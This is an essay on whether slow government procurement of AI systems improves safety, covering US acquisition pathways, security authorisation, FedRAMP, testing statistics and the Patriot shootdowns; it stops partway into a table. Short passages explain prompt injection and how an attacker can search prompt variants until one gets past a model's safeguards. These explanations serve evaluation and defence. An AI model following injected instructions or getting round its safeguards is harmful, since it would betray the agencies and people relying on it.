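# Does slow procurement make the AI that governments deploy safer, or only older?

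## How a public institution buys and approves an AI system

Acquisition, also called procurement, is the process by which an institution defines a need, then funds, contracts for, tests, approves and deploys a system to meet it. Armed forces and public agencies buy AI systems through much the same process they use for trucks and payroll software, and it often takes months or years. AI developers release new models every few months, so a model can be on sale to the public for a year before an agency's staff are allowed to use it. The question is whether the system is safer after that year or only older.

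Testing time, waiting time and the age of a system are easy to confuse. Testing time is when somebody is examining the system, and waiting time is when nobody is, because the money has not arrived or the file is in a queue. Age is the time since the developer released the system. Suppose a model is 52 weeks old on its first day of use and testers spent six of those weeks examining it. The other 46 weeks were waiting time. If the agency needs another year to approve a replacement, its staff will end up working with a two-year-old model.

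### One system, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, an army wants software that predicts from maintenance records which vehicles will break down, and a company already sells a model that could do it.

The officers who run the vehicle fleet start by writing a requirement, a statement of what they need and how well it must work. The evidence at this stage is about the need (how many vehicles break down, and at what cost), not any product. In the United States, army headquarters approves the document. Larger systems also used to need approval from a joint body representing all the services, but in 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered an end to that process. The wording matters because contractors and testers will later hold the system to it. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, lists overly prescriptive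 requirements among the problems that delay new weapons.

The institution then needs funding. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank. An official who begins a request in April 2027 is asking for money to spend from October 2028, probably on a model that does not exist yet. Congress decides whether to approve the request based on a written justification. Some programmes avoid this wait by using money they already have.

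Next, a contracting officer, the only official who can commit the government to pay, invites bids and compares them on price, technical merit and the bidders' past record. The evidence is mostly what the companies write about their own products, plus any demonstrations the army requests.

Before the software can run on an army network it needs an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision by a responsible official that the system's security risk is acceptable on that network. The official reviews a description of the system, an assessor's findings on its security controls and a list of the remaining weaknesses. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a US Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI, reports that getting an ATO routinely takes three to six months or longer in the US Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army also needs a separate assessment for each setting, because permission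 to run a system on its headquarters cloud does not cover a disconnected device in the field.

Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its specifications. Engineers from the company and the programme office feed it old maintenance records and count the breakdowns it predicts and the false alarms it raises. A model can score well on records it saw in training, so the Pentagon's test manual, as Courtney reports, requires government test data that are independent of the contractor's training data.

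Operational testing checks whether the system works for its purpose when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. At this stage, ordinary mechanics use the software in their own depot, with incomplete records and a bad connection. The software could predict nine breakdowns in ten and still fail if it sends so many warnings that the mechanics stop reading them. Each US military service has its own organisation for operational testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees their testing of major systems, but would not normally oversee a purchase as small as this one. The office is independent of the programmes it judges and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

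The testers' results go into an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated range of uses. The services do not share a standard for how much evidence is enough. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force tool that monitors aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's case. Some of that repetition is sensible, since ship turbines differ from jet engines, but some of it is unnecessary.

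The last stage is fielding, which means giving the system to its real users. The official responsible for the programme weighs the test reports against the commanders' wish to have the software, signs the approval, and arranges installation and training. In practice the stages overlap, and a serious fault can send a system back two or three stages.

### The US defence pathways

The route a programme office picks determines how many of these steps a system goes through and how strictly they are applied. The traditional route is for ships, aircraft and other large weapons. A senior official decides at a series of milestones whether the programme may go on, and the law forbids full-rate production until operational testing is complete. Among the costliest programmes, GAO counts 75 on this route, and they take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability.

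The Department of Defense uses the middle tier of acquisition to prototype and field systems within about five years. Its programmes skip much of the usual requirements process and many of the milestone reviews. The portfolio has grown large, and the department plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 most expensive programmes.

The software acquisition pathway replaces the single final product with frequent releases. A programme is supposed to get a first useful version to its users within a year of receiving money and to deliver at least yearly after that. Testing happens release by release. In 2025 the Pentagon made this its preferred route for software.

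An office may use none of these routes to buy a commercial chatbot subscription, because it can often use an existing contract or a prototype agreement. The chatbot still needs an authorization to operate (ATO). The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, bears most directly on this requirement.

### Civilian agencies and FedRAMP

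Civilian agencies rarely run military-style operational tests. Their main gate is security. Most commercial AI runs in the cloud, on the vendor's computers, so the vendor usually needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in 2022 as a standard security assessment for cloud services that handle unclassified government information. One thorough assessment is meant to serve every agency. FedRAMP approval does not replace the ATO, which each agency's own official still has to sign. Since July 2026 FedRAMP has called its approval a "certification" to keep the two apart (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). The Pentagon adds requirements for more sensitive data.

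Under the older route, a vendor could apply to FedRAMP only after finding an agency to sponsor it and grant it an ATO. FedRAMP (2025) reported that, as of mid-2024, it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, and that more than 75 others that already had an agency's authorisation were waiting for its review.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new route to authorisation, called 20x. Vendors need no sponsoring agency, and instead of writing long descriptions of their security, they demonstrate it with measurable indicators, many of which software can check automatically. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP and handles much of the government's shared purchasing, gave priority to AI services. GSA (2025) promised to cut the process "from months to a few weeks". According to its published timeline, FedRAMP had cleared its backlog by September and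 completed 144 authorisations in one fiscal year.

The full version of 20x opened to all vendors in the summer of 2026, and the older route will close to new applications on June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). 20x sorts services into four classes, from A (a starting level) to D (the most demanding). Results came more slowly than the promise suggested, and FedRAMP itself noted that more than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and the first full Class A certificate. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the search company Perplexity became the first to hold a full Class C certificate, roughly the old "moderate" level, in early November 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certificate in the same class, Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B, and Anthropic had started the process.

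A certificate of any class is evidence about the security of the service. It is not evidence that the model's answers are right.

### The White House rules on buying AI

Separate rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, cover the system's answers. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) is the main one on purchasing. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, but exempts national security systems, which excludes many military uses. Agencies must test what bidders offer "to the greatest extent practicable". When they evaluate a system independently, they must use data that they define themselves, that resemble data from real use, and that the vendor should not be able to see. Contracts must let the agency keep testing after the purchase and must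 bar vendors from training their commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its consent. The system also needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before deployment.

The strictest requirements apply to what OMB calls high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and credit. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires these systems to have testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, comments from an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may test it by querying it and studying the outputs. The agency's chief AI officer can exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and can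 waive individual requirements in writing.

Brookings found that agencies left out some of the required risk information for more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses they had already deployed in 2025. The agencies may still have run the tests, but outsiders cannot tell. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says the current rules leave more to each agency than the previous administration's did, which makes consistent practice harder.

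Two later additions concern how models behave. In December 2025 OMB ordered agencies to write two "Unbiased AI Principles" into their contracts for language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its own buyers in October 2026 how to support these principles. GSA went further with a contract clause that took effect on October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days of any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance, and the government may run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time.

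Britain has no direct counterpart to FedRAMP. Departments buy many cloud services from G-Cloud, a government catalogue with pre-agreed terms, in which suppliers describe their own security against 14 principles from the National Cyber Security Centre. Each department then judges whether the description is good enough for its data. Vendors don't wait in a national queue, but some departments have far fewer specialists to make this judgement than others. Since 2023, the Ministry of Defence has similarly been replacing one-off security accreditation with a system in which the people who run each programme are continuously responsible for its cyber risk.

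### What "safer" can mean

A system can be safer in the sense that it does its task reliably. For the maintenance software, that means predicting actual breakdowns without false alarms on the records it will process in use. Developmental and operational tests mostly measure this kind of safety.

A system can also be safer because it resists attack, and AI systems face new kinds of attack as well as the ordinary ones. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them when it reads the document. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 lists prompt injection among the threats that the Pentagon's security policy must cover, along with tampering with models and stealing them through repeated queries.

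Even a chatbot that answers every question correctly and has never been attacked can still leak personnel files if the vendor stores conversations carelessly or trains on them. FedRAMP, the ATO and the ban on training address this risk most directly.

Finally, a system can be safer because it behaves acceptably when people use it wrongly. A clerk may ask a summarising tool to decide a benefits claim, or a soldier may ask a general chatbot for something the rules forbid. A safer system refuses, warns or at least fails without much harm. GSA's clause on guardrails and OMB's demand for human oversight of high-impact uses both concern this kind of safety.

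An institution can gain on one of these counts and lose on another. For example, a six-month security review may do a great deal to protect data without showing whether the system's predictions are any good.

### Two opposed claims

People who defend the long process say it allows time for scrutiny that catches faults. Vendors test their products for the general market and have a reason to present them well. Only the buyer can try the system on its own records, with its own staff, against its own rules. The buyer also has the most leverage before it signs, because a vendor who wants the contract has a strong reason to fix what the testers find. On this view, a shorter process means fewer checks, and the faults turn up later, when a benefits office or a military unit already depends on the system.

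The opposing claim is that most of the time in procurement is spent waiting. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the government's lag in adopting AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House announcement (2025). FedRAMP's old backlog is the clearest example, since those 75 services had already passed one agency's security review and were waiting for another. FedRAMP later cleared the backlog, which shows that the queue could shrink but not whether the faster reviews missed more problems. Meanwhile, staff keep working with old systems or turn to AI tools their employer has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI.

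Defenders of scrutiny can take the missing risk information that Brookings found as a sign that agencies already check too little. Critics of delay can answer that formal requirements add months of process without reliably getting the checks done.

Part of the dispute is about how much of the elapsed time anyone spends examining the system, which could be measured. The two sides also use different comparisons. Defenders of the delay tend to compare a tested system with the same system untested, while critics compare it with whatever staff use while they wait, which may be ten-year-old software or a personal chatbot account.

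## How much of the delay is testing

The 12-year average delivery time that GAO reported in July 2026 for the costliest US weapon programmes is partly a forecast. The 43 programmes that had delivered took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 had not delivered and expected to need 149 months. GAO excluded six others because they had no current delivery date. Eight programmes had postponed steps that come before delivery, such as operational testing, without moving the delivery date, so GAO expects the average to rise.

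Much of that time goes to designing and building a new weapon. An agency that wants a chatbot is buying a product that a company already sells, so the 12-year average is a poor guide to how long it will wait. Custom software can take as long as hardware, though. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, the ground control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel it.

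### Measured times for software

The security authorisation (ATO) is often the longest step for commercial software, and it has the worst data. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government records for baseline figures on ATO times and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. The estimates that exist use different start and end points.

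Those estimates run from five weeks to three years. Five weeks is the best case for the Air Force's "Fast Track" route, in which developers and assessors work together in short sprints. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025), which draws on 17 interviews with Air Force and Navy staff, puts the ordinary time at six to 18 months, with some cases reaching 24, well above Courtney's three to six months. For civilian agencies, an Agriculture Department official told the trade publication MeriTalk that the federal average was 210 days and that his own department had done it in two months. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that an ATO can take two years (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). The three-year figure, which Carroll cites, comes from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey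 of 20 of its own projects. The firm probably sees more than its share of slow authorisations because people hire it for difficult ones.

Assessors spend some of this time checking whether the security controls work, but a lot of it goes to paperwork. The Air Force process that Porchia and Finkenstadt mapped includes 17 tasks that staff must complete in sequence in a compliance database, which takes from a few weeks to more than six months, depending on how good the documents are. In the Navy's version, the longest phase is often the one in which officials review and approve documents. In the firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time because people could not get login credentials or access to the portal they needed. Carroll also mentions a programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The officials who could have authorised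 its system had a backlog of more than a year, during which nobody was looking at the software.

The figures on contracts are better, because since 2018 the Pentagon has recorded the date it asks for bids. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) used those records to measure the time from that date to the signing of contracts and orders worth more than $250,000. The overall median fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, Federal News Network reported. For awards under $50 million, the median fell from 36 days to 29, while for larger ones it rose from 185 to 255. Most subscriptions to office AI tools would be in the smaller group. Because the measurement starts with the request for bids, it leaves out earlier planning and the wait for a budget.

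Requirements took longer to approve than most contracts took to award. AIRC (2024), a research centre that studies defence acquisition, reported that a sample of 20 Navy programmes waited 336 days on average for joint approval of one type of requirements document. Special Operations Command, which had written its own shorter process, approved 15 rapid documents in an average of 85 days each and five full-length ones in an average of 157. The joint process had an official target of 103 days. GAO found that none of the documents it selected had met the target, and the staff in charge told GAO that they had never measured how long approval took. The Secretary of Defense ordered the joint process closed in 2025, so the 336-day average describes past practice, and a small software purchase would not normally have gone through that process.

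Adding these numbers together would be a mistake, because the stages overlap and some figures are medians while others are one official's recollection. Still, for a modest software purchase, the contract seems to take about a month and the ATO between a couple of months and two years.

### What delayed 115 weapon programmes

The best evidence on what causes delay, as opposed to how long it lasts, is still about weapons. The main source is *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), which the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in response to a common complaint that testing slows programmes down. DOT&E wrote case studies of 115 of the 320 programmes on its oversight list in April 2014. All 115 had slipped by six months or more and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. It left out a small number of cases that would have been classified. The delays ran as long as 15 years,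 and the Pentagon eventually cancelled some of the programmes.

For each programme, the staff marked every cause that had contributed to the delay:

| Cause of delay | Programmes | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problems that testing found | 87 | 76% |
| – in developmental testing only | 38 | 33% |
| – in operational testing only | 17 | 15% |
| – in both | 32 | 28% |
| Programmatic problems (funding, scheduling, management) | 72 | 63% |
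| Manufacturing, software development, integration or quality control | 61 | 53% |
| Problems conducting the tests | 26 | 23% |

The four main shares add up to more than 200% because most programmes had more than one cause of delay. The 115 programmes have 246 marks in total, an average of just over two each.

"Problems conducting the tests" means that the test itself went wrong or could not start, for example because the target drones did not arrive or the ship the testers needed was at sea. Sixteen of the 26 cases were in the Navy, whose operational tests need real ships and crews. In all 26, DOT&E recorded at least one other cause.

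The missile-defence system THAAD had every kind of problem in the table and reached the Army ten years late. According to the case notes in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update of the study, the missile failed six intercept tests in a row early on, each time for a different reason. The programme then stopped flight testing for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. After testing resumed, the supply of practice targets fell behind, and two target failures prevented any flight tests in 2008 and 2009.

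Engineers spent those five years of redesign fixing a fault that a test had found, so the time was neither testing nor waiting. This is DOT&E's main point, and its *FY 2014 Annual Report* states that "fixing the deficiencies causes delays, not the testing". A programme manager could fairly reply that without the test the system would have gone out on schedule, faults included, so the test did cause the delay. Both are right, and what matters is whether fixing the fault was worth the time it took.

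Funding and management problems usually add time without anyone learning more about the system. A formal protest over the Army's choice of bidders delayed CIRCM, a device that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles, by six months. The Army had the most problems of this kind, in 26 of its 35 programmes. They were also more common in programmes with a critical cost breach, which means that the cost per unit had risen at least 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original one. Of the 34 programmes with such a breach, 82% had funding or management problems, compared with 54% of the other 81.

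### Other counts

DOT&E had done a smaller version of the study three years earlier. *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*, a December 2011 article by the office's director, J. Michael Gilmore, covered 67 programmes with significant delays or cost breaches. Testing had found performance problems in 56 of them (84%), and eight (12%) had trouble conducting the tests. Gilmore also found that operational testing in 78 programmes cost an average of 0.65% of what the Pentagon spent on acquiring the system. Managers may notice this cost because it comes late in a programme, when little money is left.

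The 2018 draft updates the case studies to 2017, and its Army list has grown to 39 programmes. Testing found performance problems in 31 of them, 28 had programmatic problems, and only four had trouble conducting tests. Those four were also on the 2014 list. Some of the delays had grown. The Rifleman Radio, for example, went from more than six years late to more than eight.

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined disputes between the military services and DOT&E. Service officials named 42 of the 454 programmes that DOT&E had overseen between 2010 and 2014 as having significant disputes over testing. GAO studied ten of the worst and concluded that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in every one. Three had considerable effects on cost or schedule, while the effects on the other seven were limited. For a new destroyer, for example, DOT&E wanted to test live missiles against an unmanned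 ship, which would have cost an extra $320 million to $470 million. On the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, a test with underwater explosions could have delayed deployment by one to six months.

GAO also heard complaints about slow approval of test plans. Some officials said that DOT&E's working-level staff would agree to a plan and senior staff would then reject it. Outright refusals were rare, with 14 against 620 approvals in five years, but a plan can wait a long time for approval. Testing creates this delay, but it doesn't clearly fit DOT&E's categories, which define test problems as trouble with resources, instruments or execution.

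### How far the count can be trusted

This evidence has an obvious weakness, because the testing office was judging whether testing causes delay and had a good deal at stake. When the 2014 briefing came out, Inside Defense noted that it could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over the office's independence. Classifying the causes took judgement, and the office changed at least one classification. In 2011 Gilmore reported that testing alone had delayed only one programme, an Army battlefield network called FBCB2, whose test had to wait a year because the unit that was supposed to run it had deployed. By 2014 the office had given FBCB2 a second cause, which let it report that test problems were never the only reason for a delay. The new classification may well be right, since the recorded delay had also grown from one year to two.

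This worries me less because other people have mostly reached the same answer. In 2011 the Pentagon's top acquisition official commissioned a separate study because programme offices were complaining about testers. The acquisition side had an incentive to blame the testers, but the study team, which interviewed senior leaders, found no significant evidence that testing typically added unplanned cost or time. A 2015 review by GAO, an outside auditor, points to the same conclusion.

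A bigger problem is that DOT&E studied only late programmes. Testing surely found faults in many punctual programmes too, and without data on them it is impossible to say how much finding a fault raises the chance of delay. Some programmes may also have stayed on time by testing less. GAO noted in 2015 that managers under pressure can see cutting or postponing tests as a way to make up time.

Counting causes is also a poor way to measure time. In the table, a test range that was unavailable for two months counts the same as a five-year redesign. DOT&E tried to address this with a regression, which estimates how each cause relates to the length of the delay. Manufacturing, software and integration problems had by far the clearest link to longer delays (a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a link this strong would rarely appear by chance). Funding and management problems came next, at 0.08. Faults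 found in operational testing were at 0.11, just above the office's threshold of 0.10. Faults found in developmental testing and trouble conducting tests were both above 0.30.

That supports the claim that test logistics do not drive long delays, although 26 cases are too few to rule out an effect. It is less favorable to the annual report's other claim, that problems found in testing "significantly affect the length of the delay", which the office's footnote supports only weakly.

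A more basic limit is that DOT&E measured slips against schedules that already included time for testing. A programme that planned two years of tests and finished them on time would show no testing delay. The study therefore shows why programmes ran late, but not what share of the 12 years went on testing.

Finally, the programmes are old and mostly hardware. By a rough count, 15 of the 115 are information systems, such as the Army's logistics software and the Pentagon's biometric database. Five of those 15 had trouble conducting tests, a higher share than in the whole sample, though the numbers are tiny. One of the five, a set of shared network services, had too few users to test it with. The biometric database ran more than four years late, and four attempts to install an upgrade failed.

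### AI purchases

Carroll's study comes closest to doing the same thing for AI, but she had no data on real approval times, so she follows an imaginary official who is trying to buy software that controls a swarm of drones. The official spends months finding someone with the authority and the time to review the system, then spends more weeks or months applying for access to two document portals, which contain different forms. Carroll concludes that new commercial vendors lose the most time in this early part of the process and that reformers have done little to fix it. She is arguing for reform and designed her story to show the obstacles, but the firm's survey of 20 projects is consistent with it.

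If that is typical, DOT&E's defence of slow weapon programmes does not apply well to AI. Weapons ran late largely because tests found faults and engineers spent years fixing them. An agency that buys a commercial chatbot usually cannot fix the model. It can restrict what staff do with it, ask the vendor for changes or buy something else, and none of these should take years. Where the only review is a security review, nobody checks for bad answers, so they cannot delay the purchase.

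Agencies could fairly easily find out how much of their own delay is testing by recording the day a file arrives at each stage, the day somebody starts working on it and the day they finish.

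## What testing before use finds and what it misses

An agency that kept such records might learn that testers had worked on a system for three months of a two-year purchase. Whether three months is enough depends on how quickly testing finds faults. Software engineers have studied this since the 1970s, and one of their simplest answers is a formula that Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979.

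### How quickly testing finds faults

Goel and Okumoto's formula is a reliability growth model, which means that it describes how a system becomes more reliable as testers find faults and engineers fix them. The system starts with some number of latent defects, faults that are present but that nobody has found yet. If every fault has the same chance of turning up in a given month of testing, testers find many in the early months and fewer later, because fewer are left. The number they can expect to have found after t months of testing is

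m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of latent defects at the start, b is the rate at which testing finds each of them, and e is a constant, about 2.718. In a hypothetical system with 100 latent defects and a discovery rate of 0.2 a month, testers would find about 18% of the remaining defects each month.

| Months of testing | Faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 55 |
| 6 | 70 | 30 |
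| 12 | 91 | 9 |
| 24 | 99 | 1 |

The first three months find 45 faults, and the whole of the second year finds eight.

In the formula, t is only the time spent testing. An agency that takes 24 months to buy a system and tests it for three of them finds about 45 faults, the same number as an agency that tests for three months and starts using the system the next day. Both systems go into use with about 55 faults, but the first agency's is 21 months older. If the first agency had tested for 12 of its 24 months, it would have found 91.

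Shortening procurement by cutting only waiting time would not leave more faults in the system, but cutting testing from three months to one would leave 82 instead of 55.

Goel and Okumoto assumed that testers work at a steady pace and use the system as its real users will. They also assumed that every fault is equally easy to find, and that engineers fix each one immediately without creating new ones. Ordinary software breaks all of these assumptions to some degree, but engineers still find the curve useful for planning.

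Assuming that all faults are equally easy to find can badly mislead people. Suppose that 80 of the 100 faults are easy to find, at a rate of 0.3 a month, and the other 20 are hard, at 0.01 a month. After three months testers have found 48 faults and after six months 68, almost the same as before. After a year they have found 80 instead of 91, and after two years 84 instead of 99. Because they find only four faults in the second year, a manager watching the log might conclude that the system was clean, when 16 of the 20 hard faults were still in it. Those faults may not matter much if the tests resemble real use, because they should then rarely show up there either. Otherwise, users may run into one in their first week.

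The idea that testing steadily reduces a fixed number of faults fits AI systems less well than ordinary software. In ordinary software, a fault is usually something specific, such as a wrong line of code, that an engineer can find and correct. A language model may answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, or go wrong only when the question is phrased in a certain way, so there is no fixed number of faults to remove. Repairs are also up to the vendor. Retraining the model to correct one behaviour may make others worse, and the vendor may replace the model altogether partway through the test.

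A buyer who tests a commercial AI model mostly learns where it fails, and can then avoid using it for the tasks it does badly. That can be valuable even if nobody fixes the failures. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003* describes how the Navy sent early versions of a targeting pod called ATFLIR to the war in Afghanistan. The pod's laser was too unreliable to guide bombs, and commanders chose not to use it in combat. The Navy later sent improved pods to Iraq, where they supported dozens of laser-guided weapons without a failure.

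### How much a clean record proves

Buyers often want to know how frequently a system will fail, not how many faults it has. After n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three.

If a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

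Running trials of an AI model is quick, but judging the answers is slow. If a benefits specialist needs ten minutes to check one answer, 300 trials take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for five people. Within a month, an agency could therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. To support a claim that it is below one in a million the same way, the agency would need three million trials, which would take one specialist about 250 working years to check. A longer approval process does not help with failures that rare, so the agency has to guard against them in other ways, such as limiting what the system may do or having a person check its output.

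The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Testing 300 rewordings of one question is closer to running one trial than 300, and error-free results on typed letters don't show how well the system will read handwritten ones.

### Patriot in 2002 and 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can work largely automatically, using a computer to classify the objects on its radar. In early 2002 the Army was testing the newest version, PAC-3, before a decision on full-rate production. Boese (2002) reported in *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* that PAC-3 missed only one of ten targets in developmental tests, which contractor personnel ran. FlightGlobal reported that DOT&E had certified these tests as realistic. But ten shots are so few that, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, one miss is compatible with a true miss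 rate of up to about 39%.

Between February and May 2002, soldiers fired the system in four operational tests. PAC-3 interceptors destroyed two of the five targets assigned to them. One interceptor missed, one hit its target without destroying it, and in each of the last three tests one failed to launch as planned. One test had a failure because a ground computer gave the missile an inaccurate cue, and another because the launcher lost power while firing.

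The last test called for firing two PAC-3s in quick succession at one target ("ripple fire"), which is the Army's doctrine against ballistic missiles. Only one launched. It hit the target, and the Missile Defense Agency titled its announcement *PAC-3 Test Successful* (2002), but nobody had demonstrated ripple fire, which was a user requirement.

Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who oversaw US missile defence programmes, called the problems "not severe". He wanted to keep deploying PAC-3 while engineers fixed them, because the United States had nothing equivalent. DOT&E judged the testing adequate and found PAC-3 effective against a limited set of threats, with shortcomings that required further tests.

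The system was used in the Iraq war in March 2003 and did well at its main task. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Defense Science Board (2005), the summary of an inquiry by a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counts eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Most of the engagements used the older PAC-2 interceptor. Before the war, engineers had corrected the software fault that DOT&E linked to an early failure to fire two missiles together. Units fired PAC-3s in pairs at two of the Iraqi missiles and succeeded both times, so the requirement that the tests had left unproven was not the problem.

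Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004).

The British inquiry into the first shootdown, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found no single cause beyond the missile itself but listed eight contributory factors. Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and by their failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Engineers had based its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, on the many types available worldwide. The criteria were therefore very broad, and the Tornado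 met them as it began its descent.

The aircraft did not answer the identification signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power, a fault the cockpit did not always display. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement.

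The Defense Science Board looked at both shootdowns and at a third incident, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. It blamed three general weaknesses. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly. The air defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriots engaged.

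None of this matches the 2002 faults, which involved launching interceptors and destroying targets, and neither inquiry traced the shootdowns to those faults. The detailed test results and the Board's full report are secret, so testers may have seen identification problems that are not public.

A longer test period for the identification system would almost certainly not have prevented the shootdowns, because the military already knew the system performed poorly. The Board noted that the problem had shown up in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. The Navy also left a known problem unresolved in a glide weapon, the Joint Standoff Weapon. DOT&E reported that the Navy's test report had recommended investigating an error in how the weapon estimated the wind, but nobody acted, and the weapons missed targets in Iraq in January 2001.

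More tests in which soldiers fired at target missiles would probably not have exposed the broad classification criteria. But a test that sent many friendly aircraft past a battery, some with broken transponders, might have done so in a few weeks. No trial on a range in New Mexico could have shown that one battery would go into combat without its communications equipment.

In any case, the Army could not realistically have run enough tests to rule out misidentifying friendly aircraft. The Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft during the war. At one mistake per million, a few misidentifications would be likely, and the Army would have needed about three million trials without a mistake to show that the rate was even that low. The Board recommended giving operators more control over what the system does, along with a working identification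 system and safe return corridors for aircraft.

### What is harder about testing AI

Patriot's software took in radar tracks and followed rules that people had written. A language model accepts anything a person can type or upload, so no tester can list the possible inputs in advance. An agency can test a model on a fair sample of last year's letters, but staff with a general chatbot will also ask it to check a spreadsheet, translate a complaint or explain a regulation, and the test covered none of that. Giving a general tool to a small group first and studying what they ask is a good idea because it provides the best sample of real use.

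Attackers are a separate difficulty because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 300 random prompts has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report that the failure rate is below 1%. An attacker who automatically runs 10,000 variations has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. For security, the useful measure is how much effort a skilled attacker needs to break the system. Testers can only learn that by attacking it themselves, and an attack method invented next year may make their estimate wrong.

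How safe an AI system is also depends on the people who use it. If a tool gets 4% of its answers wrong and staff catch three-quarters of the errors, 1% of the answers the office sends out are wrong. If staff come to trust the tool and stop checking, the figure rises to 4%. Patriot's crews are a warning, since the Army had trained them to trust the computer. Testers tend to be alert and to know that somebody is watching, so a short test probably makes a system look safer than it will be in use. DOT&E's latest annual report notes that a survey is often the only way to measure how much work and frustration a system causes its operators.

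Vendors advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. The questions may have been in a model's training data, a problem that the rules on independent test data are meant to prevent in agencies' own tests. Even if they were not, the score may not carry over to the agency's work. A model that does very well on university-level medical questions may still misread the abbreviations in a military clinic's notes. Benchmarks are cheap and take hours to run, so they are a sensible way to drop weak products before specialists spend weeks on the rest, but they are a poor basis for the final decision.

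### What the Pentagon's testers reported for 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers a year in which the office had 173 systems on its oversight list and published 28 independent evaluations. In 26 evaluations it judged the quality of the testing, rating it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some units had received a system before any operational test, and in other cases the tested version differed from the fielded one. Some ranges could not reproduce realistic conditions.

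It rates the systems as effective if they can do their mission, suitable if units can keep them running and use them safely, and survivable if they can withstand attack.

| Rating | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
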